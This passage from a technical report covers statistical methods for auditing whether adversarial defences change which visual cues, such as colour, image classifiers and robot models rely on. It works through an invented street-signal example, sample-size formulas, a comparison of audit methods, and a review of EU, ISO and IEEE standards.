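A positive D means that removing the cue lowers the defended model's accuracy more than the undefended model's. For the adversarially trained classifier in *The Shape of Events*, D in grayscale was +5 points, which could reflect greater reliance on colour, less familiarity with gray images, or both. On a task that depends on the cue, a positive D can reflect an improvement. If a defence raises accuracy from 80% to 95% and both models fall to 50% without the cue, D is +15 points because the defended model uses the cue better.

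When D is near zero, the defence may have left the model's use of the cue unchanged. But reliance on the cue could also have risen for some images and fallen for others, so that the changes cancel. The operation could be too weak to affect either model, or so strong that both fall to chance from similar starting points. With few images, a D near zero may just be noise.

The sign of D can depend on the scale. Suppose the undefended model's accuracy falls from 98% to 94% and the defended model's falls from 80% to 74%. D is +2 points, yet the undefended model's errors tripled while the defended model's rose by less than a third. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document collection, had a similar problem when comparing gains on two test sets whose accuracies were about twenty points apart, and used log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper limit. On this scale the drops in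 the example are 1.14 and 0.34, so D is −0.80. If D has different signs on the two scales, the auditor shouldn't claim that reliance went up or down.

### An invented street-scene example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model answers questions about street scenes and needs colour to answer correctly for 5% of the images. Each of those images shows a signal with a single lamp, and the model has to say whether it is red or green. The lamp's position doesn't indicate its colour, and guessing would score 50%.

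| | Needs colour (5%) | Other images (95%) | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, colour | 92% | 94% | 93.9% |
| Undefended, grayscale | 51% | 90% | 88.05% |
| Defended, colour | 58% | 93% | 91.25% |
| Defended, grayscale | 57% | 93% | 91.2% |
| Undefended drop | 41 | 4 | 5.85 |
| Defended drop | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| D | −40 | −4 | −5.8 |

The defence lowers overall accuracy by 2.65 points, which a developer might accept in return for robustness. But accuracy on the signals falls by 34 points. Signals are only 5% of the images, so this drop accounts for just 1.7 points of the overall loss.

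On the other images, D is −4, which crosses the 3-point threshold for a closer look. The results on the signals confirm the problem. In colour, the defended model has lost 34 points of the undefended model's 42-point lead over guessing. Removing the colour lowers its accuracy by only one more point, so it hardly uses colour. Its 57% in grayscale is a little above chance, so it may be using a leftover difference in brightness between the lamps. With 400 signal images, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation.

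A better defence could trigger the same warning. Suppose another defended model scores 91% on the signals in colour and 51% in grayscale, and 94% on the other images in both conditions. D on the other images is again −4, because this model has also learned to do without colour where it can. On the signals, though, D is only −1, and the model still gets 91% right in colour.

### How many images does the audit need?

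Both models process the same images, so the analysis should compare them image by image. An image that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and a paired comparison cancels much of this shared variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it gives a more sensitive test without extra work.

McNemar's test is the standard choice for comparing two models' right-or-wrong answers. It uses only the images that exactly one model gets right. Let b be the share of images that only the undefended model gets right, and c the share that only the defended model gets right. The loss in accuracy is b − c. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, and the exact version of the test calculates how often fair coin tosses would be at least this lopsided.

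Suppose the street-scene audit has 200 signal images, with b at 37% (74 images) and c at 3% (6 images). Coin tosses would almost never split 74 to 6. The standard error of the loss is

√{ [b + c − (b − c)²] / n }

or 3.8 points here, so the 95% confidence interval for the 34-point loss runs from about 27 to 41 points.

Smaller losses need more images. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number required, which in terms of b and c becomes

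n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. The sample size needed to detect a 10-point loss depends on how often the models disagree.

| Only undefended right | Only defended right | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 71 |
| 12% | 2% | 102 |
| 16.6% | 6.6% | 174 |
| 25% | 15% | 306 |

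The third row is for two models with 92% and 82% accuracy whose errors are unrelated. A defended model usually shares some errors with the original, so 174 is a conservative figure for those accuracies. The formula slightly overestimates the exact test's sensitivity, so 200 would be safer.

These images have to be cue-dependent. A random sample of street scenes would need about 3,500 images to include 174 signals. A sample of 1,000 would include about 50, enough to detect a loss of about 21 points. Collecting the signals separately takes much less work.

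Robot trials are harder to pair because no two physical attempts are identical. With independent trials, detecting a fall from 78.8% to 68.8% would take about 300 attempts per model. Watanabe and colleagues ran 80, which was plenty to detect the 30-point loss they found but probably too few to detect a 10-point one.

A bootstrap is a simpler way than a formula to get a confidence interval for D. The auditor draws images at random with replacement, keeping each image's four results together, and recalculates D. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form a 95% confidence interval. Because D combines four noisy results, estimating it often takes more images than comparing the two models directly on colour images.

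Small test sets can get the direction of a difference wrong. Lin compared two ways of choosing video frames on a 900-question benchmark and on 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions each. The difference on the full benchmark was 1.2 points, but it had the opposite sign in 35.8% of the subsets.

Showing that a defence is safe requires a confidence interval that excludes any loss larger than the limit set in advance, so failing to detect a loss is not enough. With 900 questions, Lin could rule out a 5-point difference between frame-selection methods but not a 3-point one. If a defence does no harm and the original and defended models disagree on 10% of the images, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about 250 images to rule out a 5-point loss.

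### Related images, many cues and training runs

Ten frames from one video are less informative than ten separate scenes. The number of images required grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of images per group and r is how strongly the difference between the models correlates within a group. With ten frames per clip and an r of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and 174 images become 487. The effect varies a lot in practice. Grouping questions by subject raised the requirement for one pair of language models in Kotawala's study from 432 to 13,621, while grouping by video barely widened Lin's intervals. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles this by resampling whole groups in the bootstrap.

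Testing many cues makes false alarms more likely. Testing five cues with two operations at three strengths, for example, takes 30 tests. If the tests were independent and the defence had changed nothing, there would still be a 79% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is to choose one main comparison per cue in advance and use the other results only to interpret it.

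That still leaves five tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by five, which raises the requirement from 174 images per cue to about 260. Holm's method is never less sensitive than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cues. This suits the first round of ablation tests, because a cue flagged by mistake can be cleared using the cue-dependent task. A very strict correction in the first round would make a real loss easier to miss.

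None of this accounts for random variation between training runs, so a claim about the defence in general requires testing several trained copies. Achara and colleagues averaged their results over four. Training SmolVLA once for the simulated tasks took about 114 hours on one graphics processor, so training four copies would take about 19 days. An audit of one model before release doesn't need the extra copies, because the only question is whether that model is fit to use.

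### Cost and coverage compared with other methods

Testing both models on the original images and the 30 altered versions takes 62 runs, 31 for each model. This takes little compute for an image classifier but much more for a robot model. Each of Watanabe and colleagues' evaluations on LIBERO-Spatial took 2.5 to 3.5 hours, so 62 of them would take longer than training the model. Using one strong operation for each of five cues, plus the original images, would cut this to 12 runs across both models, or 30 to 42 hours. Physical trials could then be limited to the cue-dependent tasks.

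| Method | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input ablation | Many runs, but no access to the model's internals | Cues nobody listed; whether the model ignores a cue or just doesn't need it |
| Saliency maps | Usually gradients, with about one extra pass per image | Which cue mattered when colour, texture and shape occupy the same place |
| Probes | Internal activations and labelled examples | Whether the model uses the information it contains |
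| Counterfactual images | A careful edit for every image | Effects of accidental changes made by the edit |

Saliency maps are useful at the start of an audit, when the engineer doesn't yet know which cues to test. A map that highlights the pavement instead of the signal is a reason to test whether the model relies on the background.

An auditor who probed only SmolVLA's frozen vision encoder would have missed the fault. Probes are useful after a cue-dependent task has failed, because they can help find where in the network colour information is still available.

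Counterfactual images give the most direct evidence about a single decision. If an edit turns a red lamp green and changes nothing else, the model's answer should change too. Making hundreds of clean edits takes work, although simulators and simple objects make it easier. For cues like colour, this work is probably most useful for building the cue-dependent task, with each signal appearing once in red and once in green.

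*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) looks for weak points in a defence using special examples, called canaries, planted during training. The model often failed on canaries after much smaller alterations than it took to make it fail on regular examples. The method can therefore reveal weaknesses that average robustness scores hide, but it doesn't test which cues the model uses.

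### What standards and regulators ask for

The published contents and summaries of European, ISO and IEEE documents on robustness and computer vision don't mention input ablation. None of the documents appears to require testing which cues a model uses before and after a defence.

The EU AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The Act leaves the technical details to standards, and Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the definition of robustness and the methods for assessing it remain underspecified.

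The standards are still incomplete. The European Committee for Standardization's draft on evaluating computer vision, *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), lists about forty metrics and matches them to tasks such as object detection. According to the draft, these metrics alone don't guarantee stable performance in every setting. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, lists a European project on robustness that began only in August 2026.

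Older documents focus on how well a model withstands changes. IEEE's *Standard for Robustness Testing and Evaluation* (2023) covers common corruptions and adversarial attacks on image recognition. CEN-CENELEC's technical report on neural networks, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), classes the methods as statistical, formal or empirical and has an annex on altering data. The part on statistical methods, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), is still a draft.

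Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has come closest to requesting such tests. Its guide (AESIA, 2025) lists "relevance", meaning how much each input affects the output, among the properties of a robust system. The agency considers assessing relevance essential for confirming that a system's accuracy rests on the correct factors, and allows either a person or an automatic procedure to do it. An input ablation test would fit this description, but the guide isn't legally binding. In one of the guide's examples of robustness, an image classifier should still recognise a car in a picture rotated by 5 degrees. A colour version of that test would require the same answer after a change of hue, and a model that ignored colour would get a perfect score.
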